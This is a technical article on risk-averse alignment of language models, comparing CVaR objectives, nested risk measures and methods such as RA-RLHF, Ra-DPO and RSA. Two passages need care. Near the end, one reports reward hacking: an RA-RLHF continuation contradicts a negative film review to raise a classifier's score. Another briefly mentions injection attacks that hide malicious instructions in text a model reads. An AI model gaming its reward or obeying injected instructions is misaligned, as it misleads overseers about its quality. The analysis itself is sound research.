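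The size of a low score can also mislead. CVaR depends on how far the worst rewards fall, but a Bradley-Terry reward measures how reliably annotators reject a response, not how much harm it does. For two responses to the same prompt, Policy B's gap of 10 between ordinary and disastrous responses implies odds of about 22,000 to 1 that an annotator prefers the ordinary one. Annotators might reject harmless gibberish this reliably, yet reject a dangerous answer only slightly more often than not.

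## Deciding what the tail is taken over

A developer who has chosen CVaR still has to decide what counts as one outcome. The worst 5% could mean 5% of all responses, 5% of the responses to each prompt, or 5% of prompts, annotators or tokens. These choices can favour different policies even with the same risk measure and reward model.

Let $X$ be a random prompt, $Y$ the policy's response and $r(X,Y)$ its reward. The main options are:

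| Tail taken over | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| All responses, pooled | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(X,Y)\big)$ |
| Responses within each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(X,Y) \mid X\big)\big]$ |
| Prompts | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(m(X)\big)$, with $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,Y)]$ |
| Annotators | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(m(A)\big)$, with $m(a) = \mathbb{E}[r_a(X,Y)]$ |
| Strata | $\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y) \mid X \in g\big]$ |
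| Tokens or steps | $\rho_1\big(R_1 + \rho_2(R_2 + \dots + \rho_T(R_T))\big)$ |

In the annotator row, $A$ is a random annotator and $r_a$ is a reward fitted to annotator $a$'s own preferences. In the last row, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and each $\rho_t$ is a risk measure in reward form, such as CVaR. If $\alpha$ is at most the worst-off prompt's share of the data, the CVaR over prompts is that prompt's mean reward. The same holds for annotators.

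### Two prompts, two improvements

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$ and that users send only two prompts, a coding prompt and a legal prompt, equally often. The policy's answer to the coding prompt gets a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its answer to the legal prompt always gets a reward of 2.

When the responses to both prompts are pooled, 5% earn 0, 50% earn 2 and 45% earn 10. The worst 20% of the pool is the 5% that earn 0 plus another 15% that earn 2, so the pooled CVaR is $(0.05 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 2)/0.2 = 1.5$. Within the coding prompt, the worst 20% is half zeros and half tens, so its CVaR is 5. The legal prompt's CVaR is 2, so the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 3.5. The prompt means are 9 and 2, so the worst prompt mean is 2.

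Now suppose that the developer can afford one improvement: remove the coding failures, or raise the legal answer from 2 to 3.

| | Current policy | Coding failures removed | Legal answer raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Pooled CVaR | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Average of per-prompt CVaRs | 3.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Worst prompt mean | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two improvements score the same on the mean. Removing the coding failures scores much better on the per-prompt measure, while improving the legal answer scores better on the pooled measure and the worst-prompt mean.

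The per-prompt measure puts extra weight on the worst answers to each prompt, such as the occasional useless answer to a coding question that usually gets an excellent one. It gives no extra weight to legal questions, which get a poor answer every time, because the CVaR of a constant reward is that reward. The pooled measure covers both cases, but its tail can also fill with prompts on which no policy could do well. If the best possible score on the legal prompt were 2, pooled CVaR could never rise above 2, and once the coding failures were gone, further improvements would not raise it.

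### Pooled CVaR never exceeds the per-prompt average

The ordering in the example, 1.5 against 3.5, holds in general. Write $Z = r(X,Y)$ and use the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, in which CVaR is the maximum over a threshold $\eta$. For any fixed $\eta$,

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+ \mid X\big]\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z \mid X)\big]$$

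The inequality holds because each prompt's CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds, so it is at least the value at $\eta$. Maximising the left-hand side over $\eta$ gives pooled CVaR and leaves the right-hand side unchanged, which completes the proof. The two sides are then equal only if a single threshold is optimal for almost every prompt. They differ here because the coding prompt needs a threshold of 10 and the legal prompt a threshold of 2.

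This also follows from what the adversary in the dual form can change. Under the per-prompt measure, it can make bad responses to a prompt more common, but it can't change how often each prompt arrives. Under the pooled measure, it can do both. When prompts are ranked by their means, it can change only the mix of prompts, so pooled CVaR never exceeds that measure either. If pooled CVaR is at least 1, so are the other two measures.

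The converse is false, so the previous section's bound on unnamed groups holds only with the pooled measure. For example, people with legal questions are half of all users and have a mean reward of 2, below the per-prompt average of 3.5.

Published methods use different tails. RA-RLHF, the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues, samples one response to each prompt in a batch and trains on the lowest returns across the batch, which is a pooled tail. One response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish an unlucky answer from a typical one. Liu and colleagues write their 2026 objective as an average of per-prompt CVaRs and attribute the same objective to RA-RLHF, even though RA-RLHF pools its tail. Their own method uses a per-prompt tail because it predicts a separate threshold for each prompt. If the threshold network received only the risk level, the same formula would give pooled CVaR.

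The two methods also rank responses by different quantities. RA-RLHF uses the reward model's score, whereas Liu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty first, so a response can fall in their tail because the policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does. Chaudhary and colleagues evaluate RA-RLHF on a third tail, the prompts whose text scores worst on its own.

### Rewards that can't be compared across prompts

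Pooling rewards across prompts treats a reward of 2 on a legal prompt as worse than a reward of 10 on a coding prompt. Human comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't establish this, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model.

If the reward model subtracted 5 from every legal answer, it would predict the same preferences, but the legal answer would score −3, below the coding failures, and the legal prompt would fill the whole tail. If it added 5 instead, the improvement with the higher pooled CVaR would change from the legal one to the coding one. The legal answer would score 7, so removing the coding failures would give a pooled CVaR of 7, while improving the legal answer by 1 would give $0.15 \times 8/0.2 = 6$. Annotators' choices could not distinguish the shifted rewards from the original ones.

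The per-prompt average doesn't have this problem because CVaR is translation invariant. A shift changes one prompt's CVaR by the same constant for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The per-prompt average is therefore safer than the pooled tail for a developer who has only pairwise comparisons.

In practice, a reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may learn meaningful constants. For example, it might give low scores to every reply in a hostile conversation. But the training loss doesn't favour sensible constants over arbitrary ones. RA-RLHF's experiments don't test this, because their rewards come from sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which grade each text on one scale.

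DPO has the same gap, because it never computes the constant that separates its log-ratios from rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, write this constant as $\beta \log Z(x)$, with

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a normalising factor, not the random reward $Z$ above. Ranking the log-ratios across prompts amounts to subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from each reward before ranking. The subtracted term is close to the reference model's mean reward on the prompt when $\beta$ is large, and close to the reward of that model's best responses when $\beta$ is small.

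The same problem is harder to solve when the tail is taken over groups of annotators. Suppose that developers fit one reward model to each of two groups, and the policy earns a mean of 1 from the younger annotators' model and 3 from the older annotators' model. Adding 5 to every reward in the younger group's model changes none of its predicted preferences, but it makes the older group the worst-off. Averaging over prompts doesn't help, because the comparison is between different reward models. A group whose members agree with each other also produces larger reward gaps than a divided group, even if both care equally about the outcome. Group-robust DPO (GR-DPO) avoids the constants by comparing groups' losses on preference pairs, but those losses still depend on how divided each group is.

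### Three ways to make rewards comparable

One remedy is to score each response relative to a reference model:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

Any prompt-specific constant appears in both terms and cancels. A variant uses the probability that the response beats a random response from the reference model, which also puts every score between 0 and 1.

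These scores measure improvement over the reference, not quality. If the current policy in the example is the reference, every legal answer scores 0 and coding answers score 1 or −9. Removing the coding failures now raises pooled CVaR more (from −2.25 to 0) than improving the legal answer does (to −1.5). If the legal prompt stood for a language in which the reference model always did badly, the tail would no longer reflect that disadvantage after this correction. The baseline also needs several reference responses per prompt, and errors in it push some prompts into the tail by accident.

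Absolute ratings keep the level because annotators grade each response on its own, say from 1 to 10 with a written description of each grade, and the reward model learns to predict the grade. However, people find comparisons easier than grading, which is the main advantage of comparisons. Graders can also reintroduce the shift. If a strict grader marks all the answers in one language and scores them two points lower than other graders would, a pooled tail will make that language look like a failure. Having every grader mark a shared set of responses helps detect this, if they can all read the responses.

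A separate cost model, like the one in Safe RLHF, fixes only the zero point of the cost scale. Subtracting 5 from one prompt's costs would contradict the annotators' safe and unsafe labels by making harmful responses look harmless. But the labels don't determine how far above zero a harmful response should be, so a mild insult and a leaked home address could both be assigned a cost of 4 if they are equally easy to recognise as harmful. The cost model also covers only harm, so legal answers that are safe but useless won't appear in its tail.

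For harm, this still seems the best basis for a pooled tail, because a label such as "unsafe" means roughly the same thing on every prompt. For helpfulness, developers without trustworthy absolute ratings are better off with the per-prompt average, plus a separate check on the prompts or strata it neglects.

### Nested risk and time consistency

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The measures so far are static, meaning they apply once, to the reward of the finished response. A nested measure applies at every step, working backwards from the end. It first gives a value to each possible last step, then applies the risk measure to those values at the step before, and repeats this back to the first step.

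In the two-prompt example, a prompt arrives and then the policy samples a response. The per-prompt average is a nested measure, with a mean over prompts on the outside and CVaR on the inside. Ranking prompts by their means puts CVaR on the outside and the mean on the inside. Using CVaR at both steps gives 2, because the per-prompt CVaRs are 5 and 2, and the worst 20% of prompts all have the value 2. Pooled CVaR isn't nested in this way.

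The main theoretical argument for nesting is time consistency. A measure is time-consistent if, whenever two plans earn the same reward until the next step and the first scores at least as high as the second in every situation that could arise then, the first also scores at least as high now. Static CVaR is not time-consistent. For example, the policy might be able to give a cautious coding answer that always earns 4. Once a coding prompt has arrived, the current answers have the higher CVaR, 5 against 4, and on the legal prompt the two plans are the same. Before any prompt has arrived, however, the cautious plan has the higher pooled CVaR, 2 against 1.5. Nested measures can't reverse in this way because they are monotonic, so a higher value at a later step can't lower the value at an earlier one.

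How much this matters for preference tuning is debatable, because a developer commits to one set of weights before any prompt arrives and doesn't reconsider halfway through a response. Zhang and colleagues prefer nested measures mainly because these satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a partial response through the values of its continuations, so an algorithm can work one token at a time. They also object that static measures can make the best policy depend on the whole history. That is a problem for a robot that acts on its current position, but a language model already conditions each token on the prompt and all the text so far.

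Nesting also makes the risk level hard to interpret. Suppose that 4% of responses fail and each failure has a loss of 1. Static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is then $0.04/0.2 = 0.2$. If one token decides the failure, nested CVaR is also 0.2. If failure instead requires two bad tokens in a row, each with a 20% chance, nested CVaR is 1, the same as for certain failure. This is because the worst 20% of continuations after one bad token all fail, so the CVaR at that point is 1, and the worst 20% of opening tokens all lead there. Nested CVaR is therefore not law-invariant, since it changes with the number of tokens that decide the failure even when the probability of failure stays the same. It can also depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

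Zhang and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative. That is true here but not always, since in the two-prompt example nested CVaR is 2 and pooled CVaR is only 1.5. The entropic risk measure avoids the discrepancy, because applying it step by step to a total loss gives the same result as applying it once at the end:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\gamma \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L} \mid X]}\Big] = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big]$$

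### Ra-DPO puts the tail on drift

Zhang and colleagues turn nested risk into a training method, risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO). It keeps the preference margin $u$ from DPO and adds a term for how far the policy has drifted from the reference model at each token:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

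Here $z$ ranges over possible next tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\Phi$ is a risk measure. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is a KL divergence, and the method reduces to an earlier one, TDPO. If $\Phi$ is CVaR over the upper tail, each term averages over the tokens whose probability the policy has reduced most.

The training loss is $-\log\sigma(u - \delta)$, where $\delta$ is $\beta$ times the drift along the rejected response minus the drift along the preferred one. This loss falls when the policy drifts further along preferred responses. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, gives $\delta$ an adjustable weight and blocks the gradient through the preferred-response term, so training can only reduce drift along rejected responses.

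Ra-DPO therefore selects its tail by ranking tokens by drift, without a reward or harm score, and the direction of drift matters a great deal. If the reference model gives a rare token a probability of 2%, the policy cuts it to 1%, and one other token has the remaining probability, the average drift over the worst 5% is 0.27, while the KL divergence is 0.004. If the policy instead doubles a rare harmful token from 1% to 2%, that average is only 0.01, so CVaR makes the method much more sensitive to lost abilities but hardly more sensitive to new harms.

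The experiments match this aim. The team trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Ra-DPO generally drifted less than TDPO and matched or exceeded it in reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implied reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Ra-DPO₂ had a length-controlled win rate of 55.7%, compared with 52.2% for the second version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The paper names the opponent as GPT-4 in one place and as a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model in another. The Pythia model is far more plausible, given how small the trained models are.

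Zhang and colleagues warn that their Ra-DPO method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content, and suggest combining it with a separate cost function. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), another token-level method, estimates risk for each token directly. On a school mathematics problem, its risk maps show lower and steadier risk than those of ordinary DPO, though some elevated risk remains on safety data. Because the maps show estimated risk, they can't reveal harmful passages that the estimate misses.

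### Risk-aware stepwise alignment adds a cost

The same team followed its own suggestion in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (2025). Their method, RSA, builds on SACPO, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues presented in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). SACPO tunes a model for helpfulness, then tunes the result for safety, without any risk measure.

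RSA starts from a constrained problem in which both reward and cost have nested risk values, and solves it in two stages, as SACPO does. The first stage produces a helpful model. The second stage tunes for safety using a loss like that of Ra-DPO₂, with the helpful model as the reference. A practical variant tunes for safety with a deliberately large weight on cost and then averages the parameters of the helpful and safe models, which avoids adjusting a multiplier during training.

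In this final loss, the risk measure again applies to log-ratios between token probabilities. The only information about harm comes from annotators' judgments of which response in each pair is safer. The theory is about rare, harmful responses, but the tail used in training still consists of tokens on which the policy has drifted from the helpful model.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 comparisons from the Safe RLHF project. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF, SACPO or Ra-DPO, and its safety scores varied less. These results are encouraging, but the worst 5% of 83 prompts is about four prompts, too few to measure a rare failure.

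A further test used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. These are the results under injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in the material that a model reads:

| Method | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
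| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

Recall is the share of unsafe interactions that the model flags, specificity is the share of safe ones that it does not flag, and F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Both versions of RSA have higher F1 scores than SACPO. But the CVaR version missed 19% of the unsafe interactions, compared with 9% for the entropic version and 17% for SACPO, which has no risk measure. The CVaR version's advantage was higher specificity. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises danger in a record of an interaction, which is a different skill from not producing harmful responses itself.

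## Training on the worst outputs

The last two methods in the previous section, Ra-DPO and RSA, apply their risk measures to changes in token probabilities. The methods in this section apply risk measures to the scores of finished responses, so each has to improve the policy using mainly the worst-scoring responses.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Let $R$ be the reward of a sampled response, $\theta$ the policy's weights and $\nabla$ the gradient with respect to $\theta$. For the average reward, reinforcement learning uses the identity

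$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Moving the weights in the direction of the vector $\nabla \log \pi(Y \mid X)$ makes response $Y$ more likely. Subtracting a constant baseline from $R$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = 0$. Developers usually subtract roughly the average reward, so training makes better-than-average responses more likely and the others less likely.

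For CVaR, start from the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, which maximises over a threshold $\eta$. A small change in the policy also moves the best threshold, but that has no first-order effect, because the expression is flat in $\eta$ at its maximum. So the threshold can stay at the quantile $q$ while we differentiate the expectation:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q - R)_+\, \nabla \log \pi\big] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}\,(R - q)\, \nabla \log \pi\big]$$

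This assumes that the best threshold is unique. In practice, developers average over a batch and use the batch's own $\alpha$-quantile for $q$.

Responses above $q$ have zero weight and those below it have negative weight, so the gradient only makes bad responses less likely, and it pushes hardest on the worst. The probability it removes has to go to other responses, but the formula doesn't distinguish among those above $q$, so a fabricated answer that scores well counts the same as an honest one.

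The baseline $q$ is essential here. With some other constant $b$ in its place, the expectation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}(R - b)\nabla \log \pi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}(R - q)\nabla \log \pi\big] + (q - b)\,\nabla P(R \le q)$$

where the last gradient holds $q$ fixed. If $b$ is the average reward within the tail, it is below $q$, and the extra term pushes the policy towards giving more responses that score below $q$. Standard training code subtracts averages by default, so this mistake is easy to make.

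### Most of the batch carries no signal

In a batch of 128 responses with $\alpha = 0.05$, only about six have a non-zero weight. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the estimated tail average is about 4.5 times as noisy as it would be with 128 tail responses. To get that many, the developer would have to generate and score a batch of 2,560.

One remedy is to sample bad outcomes more often and correct for the oversampling with importance weights. Suppose that 2% of prompts are hostile and produce nearly all of the worst responses. A batch of 128 prompts contains two or three hostile ones on average. If the developer raises their share to 20%, the batch contains about 26. Each hostile prompt then gets a weight of $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, and each ordinary prompt gets $0.98/0.80 = 1.225$. The developer also has to use these weights when calculating the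 quantile. Without them, training optimises CVaR as if a fifth of prompts were hostile in deployment.

Greenberg and colleagues included sampling of this kind in CeSoR, their 2022 risk-averse reinforcement learning algorithm. As Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, CeSoR draws more episodes from difficult conditions while still looking for strategies that succeed in them. RA-RLHF borrows CeSoR's risk schedule, described below, but draws its prompts from the training set without such weights. For its toxicity tasks, however, Chaudhary and colleagues built training sets in which 30% of the examples were toxic. The tail is therefore defined relative to that mixture, in which the failures RA-RLHF trains on were common.

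The same idea can apply to responses. A second model could propose bad answers, and each answer would be weighted by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the second model. But a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the second model does, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and one response can dominate the batch. Capping the weights prevents this but biases the estimate. Changing the mix of prompts is easier, but it helps only with prompts that someone can recognise as difficult.

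### Blindness to success

A tail objective can also ignore the examples from which the policy has most to learn. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one, and a share $p$ of responses is unsafe. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - p/\alpha\big)$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is 0, and it would still be 0 if the policy cut its unsafe responses to 10%. The gradient is also zero, because every response in the tail has a reward equal to the threshold. The objective discards all the safe responses, even though they make up most of the batch and the policy could learn from them.

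Finer scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. If nearly every reply to a hostile message is an insult, the gradient shifts the policy from vicious insults toward mild ones. The occasional polite reply scores above the threshold, so training doesn't directly reinforce it, and the policy may end up producing mild insults.

CeSoR deals with this by starting with a large $\alpha$ and lowering it gradually. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR in the example is the mean, $1 - p$, and any reduction in unsafe responses raises it. The signal remains as long as $\alpha$ stays above $p$. With 30% of responses unsafe, $\alpha$ can safely fall to 0.4, but it should reach 0.2 only after the policy has brought the unsafe share below 20%. If the schedule is fixed in advance, $\alpha$ can fall below $p$ before the policy has improved enough.

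### How RA-RLHF works

RA-RLHF builds this schedule into ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tune the base model on positive or non-toxic text, so that good responses are already fairly likely. Each training iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw $B$ prompts and sample one response to each.
2. Score the responses with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep the $B_0$ responses with the lowest returns and discard the rest.
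4. Update the policy on the kept responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.

The schedule determines $B_0$. For the first $i_0$ iterations, the method keeps the whole batch. It then shrinks the kept part at a constant rate until it reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch at iteration $\lceil \rho M \rceil$, where $M$ is the total number of iterations and $\rho$ a setting between 0 and 1:

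$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B \cdot \max\big(\alpha,\; 1 - K(i - i_0)\big) \Big\rceil, \qquad K = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil \rho M \rceil - i_0}$$

The published settings give these schedules for two of the three tasks, film reviews from IMDB and comments from Wikipedia talk pages collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company:

| | IMDB reviews | Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, $M$ | 194 | 288 |
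| Batch size, $B$ | 128 | 128 |
| Risk level, $\alpha$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Iterations with the full batch | 30 | 30 |
| Final size reached at iteration | 185 | 274 |
| Responses kept at the end | 52 | 26 |
| Average share of the batch kept | 73% | 62% |

Policies trained this way reach the stated risk level only for about the last 5% of training. For film reviews, that level means training on the worst 40% of responses. Chaudhary and colleagues motivate the method with rare, high-stakes events, but with these settings the policy trains on the weaker part of an ordinary distribution.

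### What the update reinforces

The CVaR gradient weights each response by $R - q$, whereas RA-RLHF uses PPO, which weights each response by its advantage. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and the advantage is how far the outcome exceeded that prediction. RA-RLHF updates the critic on the kept responses too. The implementation then whitens the advantages, which normally means shifting them to a mean of 0 and scaling them to a variance of 1.

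Suppose the kept responses have returns of −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the critic predicted the same return for all of them. The threshold is −1, so the CVaR gradient gives them weights proportional to −3, −2, −1 and 0. After whitening, the weights are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Because of this extra term from the wrong baseline, PPO makes the last two responses more likely, even though they are among the worst in the batch.

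The effect is harmless if the prompt alone determines which responses end up in the tail. When every response to a hostile prompt scores badly, the method trains on the full range of responses, and any baseline works. RA-RLHF then amounts to ordinary RLHF concentrated on difficult prompts. But when a prompt usually gets a good answer and occasionally a terrible one, the method trains only on the bad answers and may reinforce the least bad among them.

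RA-RLHF is therefore better suited to hard prompts than to rare lapses on easy ones. This matches one of its stated aims, to focus training on hazardous prompts. A developer worried about rare lapses should use $R - q$ directly and turn off mean subtraction in the normalisation.

### RA-RLHF's results

In each task, the model continues a text. It gets the opening of a film review and should finish it positively, or it gets the opening of a comment or web page and should continue it without toxicity. The third task uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. The base model is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues report the average score of the continuations over a tail of test prompts, where higher is better:

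| Method | IMDB, sentiment | Jigsaw, non-toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on positive text | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour, and its results come from a larger version of GPT-2. RA-RLHF performed best on all three tasks. On the two toxicity tasks, its lead over RLHF is several times the variation between the three training seeds. On film reviews, the lead is larger but less certain, because the standard deviations across seeds were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF.

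The tail in this table is a set of prompts. For film reviews, these are the prompts whose own text scored −2.5 or lower. The figures are averages over all continuations of those prompts, so they measure how well a policy handles hostile prompts. A policy could score well and still give an appalling answer to one hostile prompt in a hundred, or to a harmless prompt.

According to the paper's appendix, the classifiers that scored the outputs also served as the reward models in training, a sentiment classifier for IMDB and a toxicity classifier for Jigsaw. The results therefore show that RA-RLHF raises the proxy reward on hard prompts. No person or separate model judged whether the continuations were better.

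One of the paper's samples shows why that matters. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The classifier scored RLHF's continuation −1.50. RA-RLHF continued with "was fantastic and I loved", then moved on to learning things in college. Its continuation got a much higher score, 0.69, even though it contradicts the start of the review.

Chaudhary and colleagues did check for some cruder forms of reward hacking. RA-RLHF's outputs were about as long as RLHF's or longer, had a similar variety of words and phrases, and didn't just repeat a word such as "great". Perplexity on film reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4, and the team took this small increase as a sign that the text stayed coherent. But they calculated perplexity on a fixed set of positive human-written reviews, so it measures how well the model predicts those reviews, not whether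 its own text makes sense.

The gains also extended beyond the tail. The team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on film reviews:

| GPT-J on IMDB | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, all prompts | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Mean reward, tail prompts | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Perplexity | 22.1 | 23.0 |

This was a single run that covered 70% of the training data. GPT-2 showed the same pattern on RealToxicityPrompts, where the overall mean rose from 4.29 to 4.58.

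The higher mean is puzzling because RLHF maximises the mean directly. If both methods had finished training and could move equally far from the reference model, a tail objective shouldn't achieve a higher mean than RLHF. Either RLHF had more to gain from further training or RA-RLHF moved further. Both methods adjust the KL coefficient $\beta$ to reach the same target divergence, but RA-RLHF measures the divergence only on the responses it keeps.

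A test of different risk levels gives a similar result. As $\alpha$ fell from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2, the average reward on film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. Hard prompts may be more useful for training, since the policy already does well on easy ones. Another possible explanation is that discarding the best responses makes the optimisation more aggressive overall. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence over all prompts would help separate these explanations.

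The paper offers little evidence that the warm start matters. The average reward was 1.62 with one iteration on the full batch and 1.57 with 30. The share of the batch kept still shrank gradually in both runs, so this comparison doesn't test starting training at the final risk level.

### Learning the threshold

Liu and colleagues use their network, trained alongside the policy, to predict the threshold $\eta$ instead of sorting each batch. Each response above the threshold raises $\eta$ by one unit, and each response below it lowers $\eta$ by $1/\alpha - 1$ units. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the decrease is 4 units, so the updates balance when one response in five is below the threshold.

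The policy update gives the same weight, $\eta$, to every response above the threshold. Below it, the weight is

$$\eta - \frac{\eta - G}{\alpha} - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

where $G$ is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The constant $\eta$ has no effect on average, which leaves the CVaR gradient and a further push of $\beta/\alpha$ against every tail response. The further push arises because changing the policy also changes the penalty inside $G$. In ordinary RLHF this term averages to zero, so standard code can ignore it. In a tail it doesn't.

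The learned threshold has two advantages over sorting. It accumulates evidence across batches, so it needn't depend on the few responses near the cut-off in one batch. It also keeps the correct baseline, so the exact update never rewards a response for being merely less bad than the rest of the tail. The batch is still small, however. Each update uses 8 prompts with 32 responses to each, and the paper's bound on the squared error of the threshold's gradient is proportional to

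$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{4BN}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts, $N$ the number of responses per prompt and $\alpha_{\min}$ the smallest risk level in training. With 8 prompts and 32 responses, the first term is 128 times the second. More responses per prompt would barely reduce the bound, while more prompts would. Halving the smallest risk level quadruples it.

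### One policy for many risk levels

A developer may want a cautious model for medical questions and a freer one for fiction. RA-RLHF would need a separate training run for each. In risk-conditioned RLHF, Liu and colleagues train one policy that takes the risk level $\alpha$ as an input. They freeze the base model and add five small sets of parameter changes to its attention layers. A gating network turns $\alpha$ into five weights, which the policy uses to blend these changes. For Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

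A developer could instead train a few policies separately and blend their outputs, but this takes several training runs, and the blend can miss a good answer that none of the policies gives often. Suppose a cautious policy refuses a request 98% of the time, a permissive one answers it bluntly 98% of the time, and each gives a careful, partial answer 1% of the time. Averaging their logits (the scores each model converts into probabilities) produces the careful answer only about 5% of the time, even if that answer is ideal at an intermediate risk level. A policy trained at several risk levels can learn it directly.

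Liu and colleagues trained at risk levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They prove that the shortfall at an untrained level is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, $h$ is the spacing between them and $L$ limits how fast CVaR can change with $\alpha$. But $L$ is at least the range of possible rewards divided by the smallest $\alpha$. With a spacing of 0.2 and a smallest level of 0.1, $2Lh$ is at least four times the range of rewards. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, and the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

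For each test prompt, the team sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. Unlike RA-RLHF's evaluation, this measures a tail of outputs. The table gives results for two tasks, harmlessness on data from the Safe RLHF project and positive sentiment on film reviews:

| Pythia-70M policy | Harmlessness, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Harmlessness, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Sentiment, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Sentiment, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
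|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

At each risk level, the risk-conditioned policy nearly matches a policy trained specifically for that level. On film reviews, training at 0.1 gives better worst cases, while training at 0.9 gives a better broad average. The policy trained at 0.9 has a worse tail than the untrained model (0.29 against 0.52), although scores on this task varied a lot between seeds.

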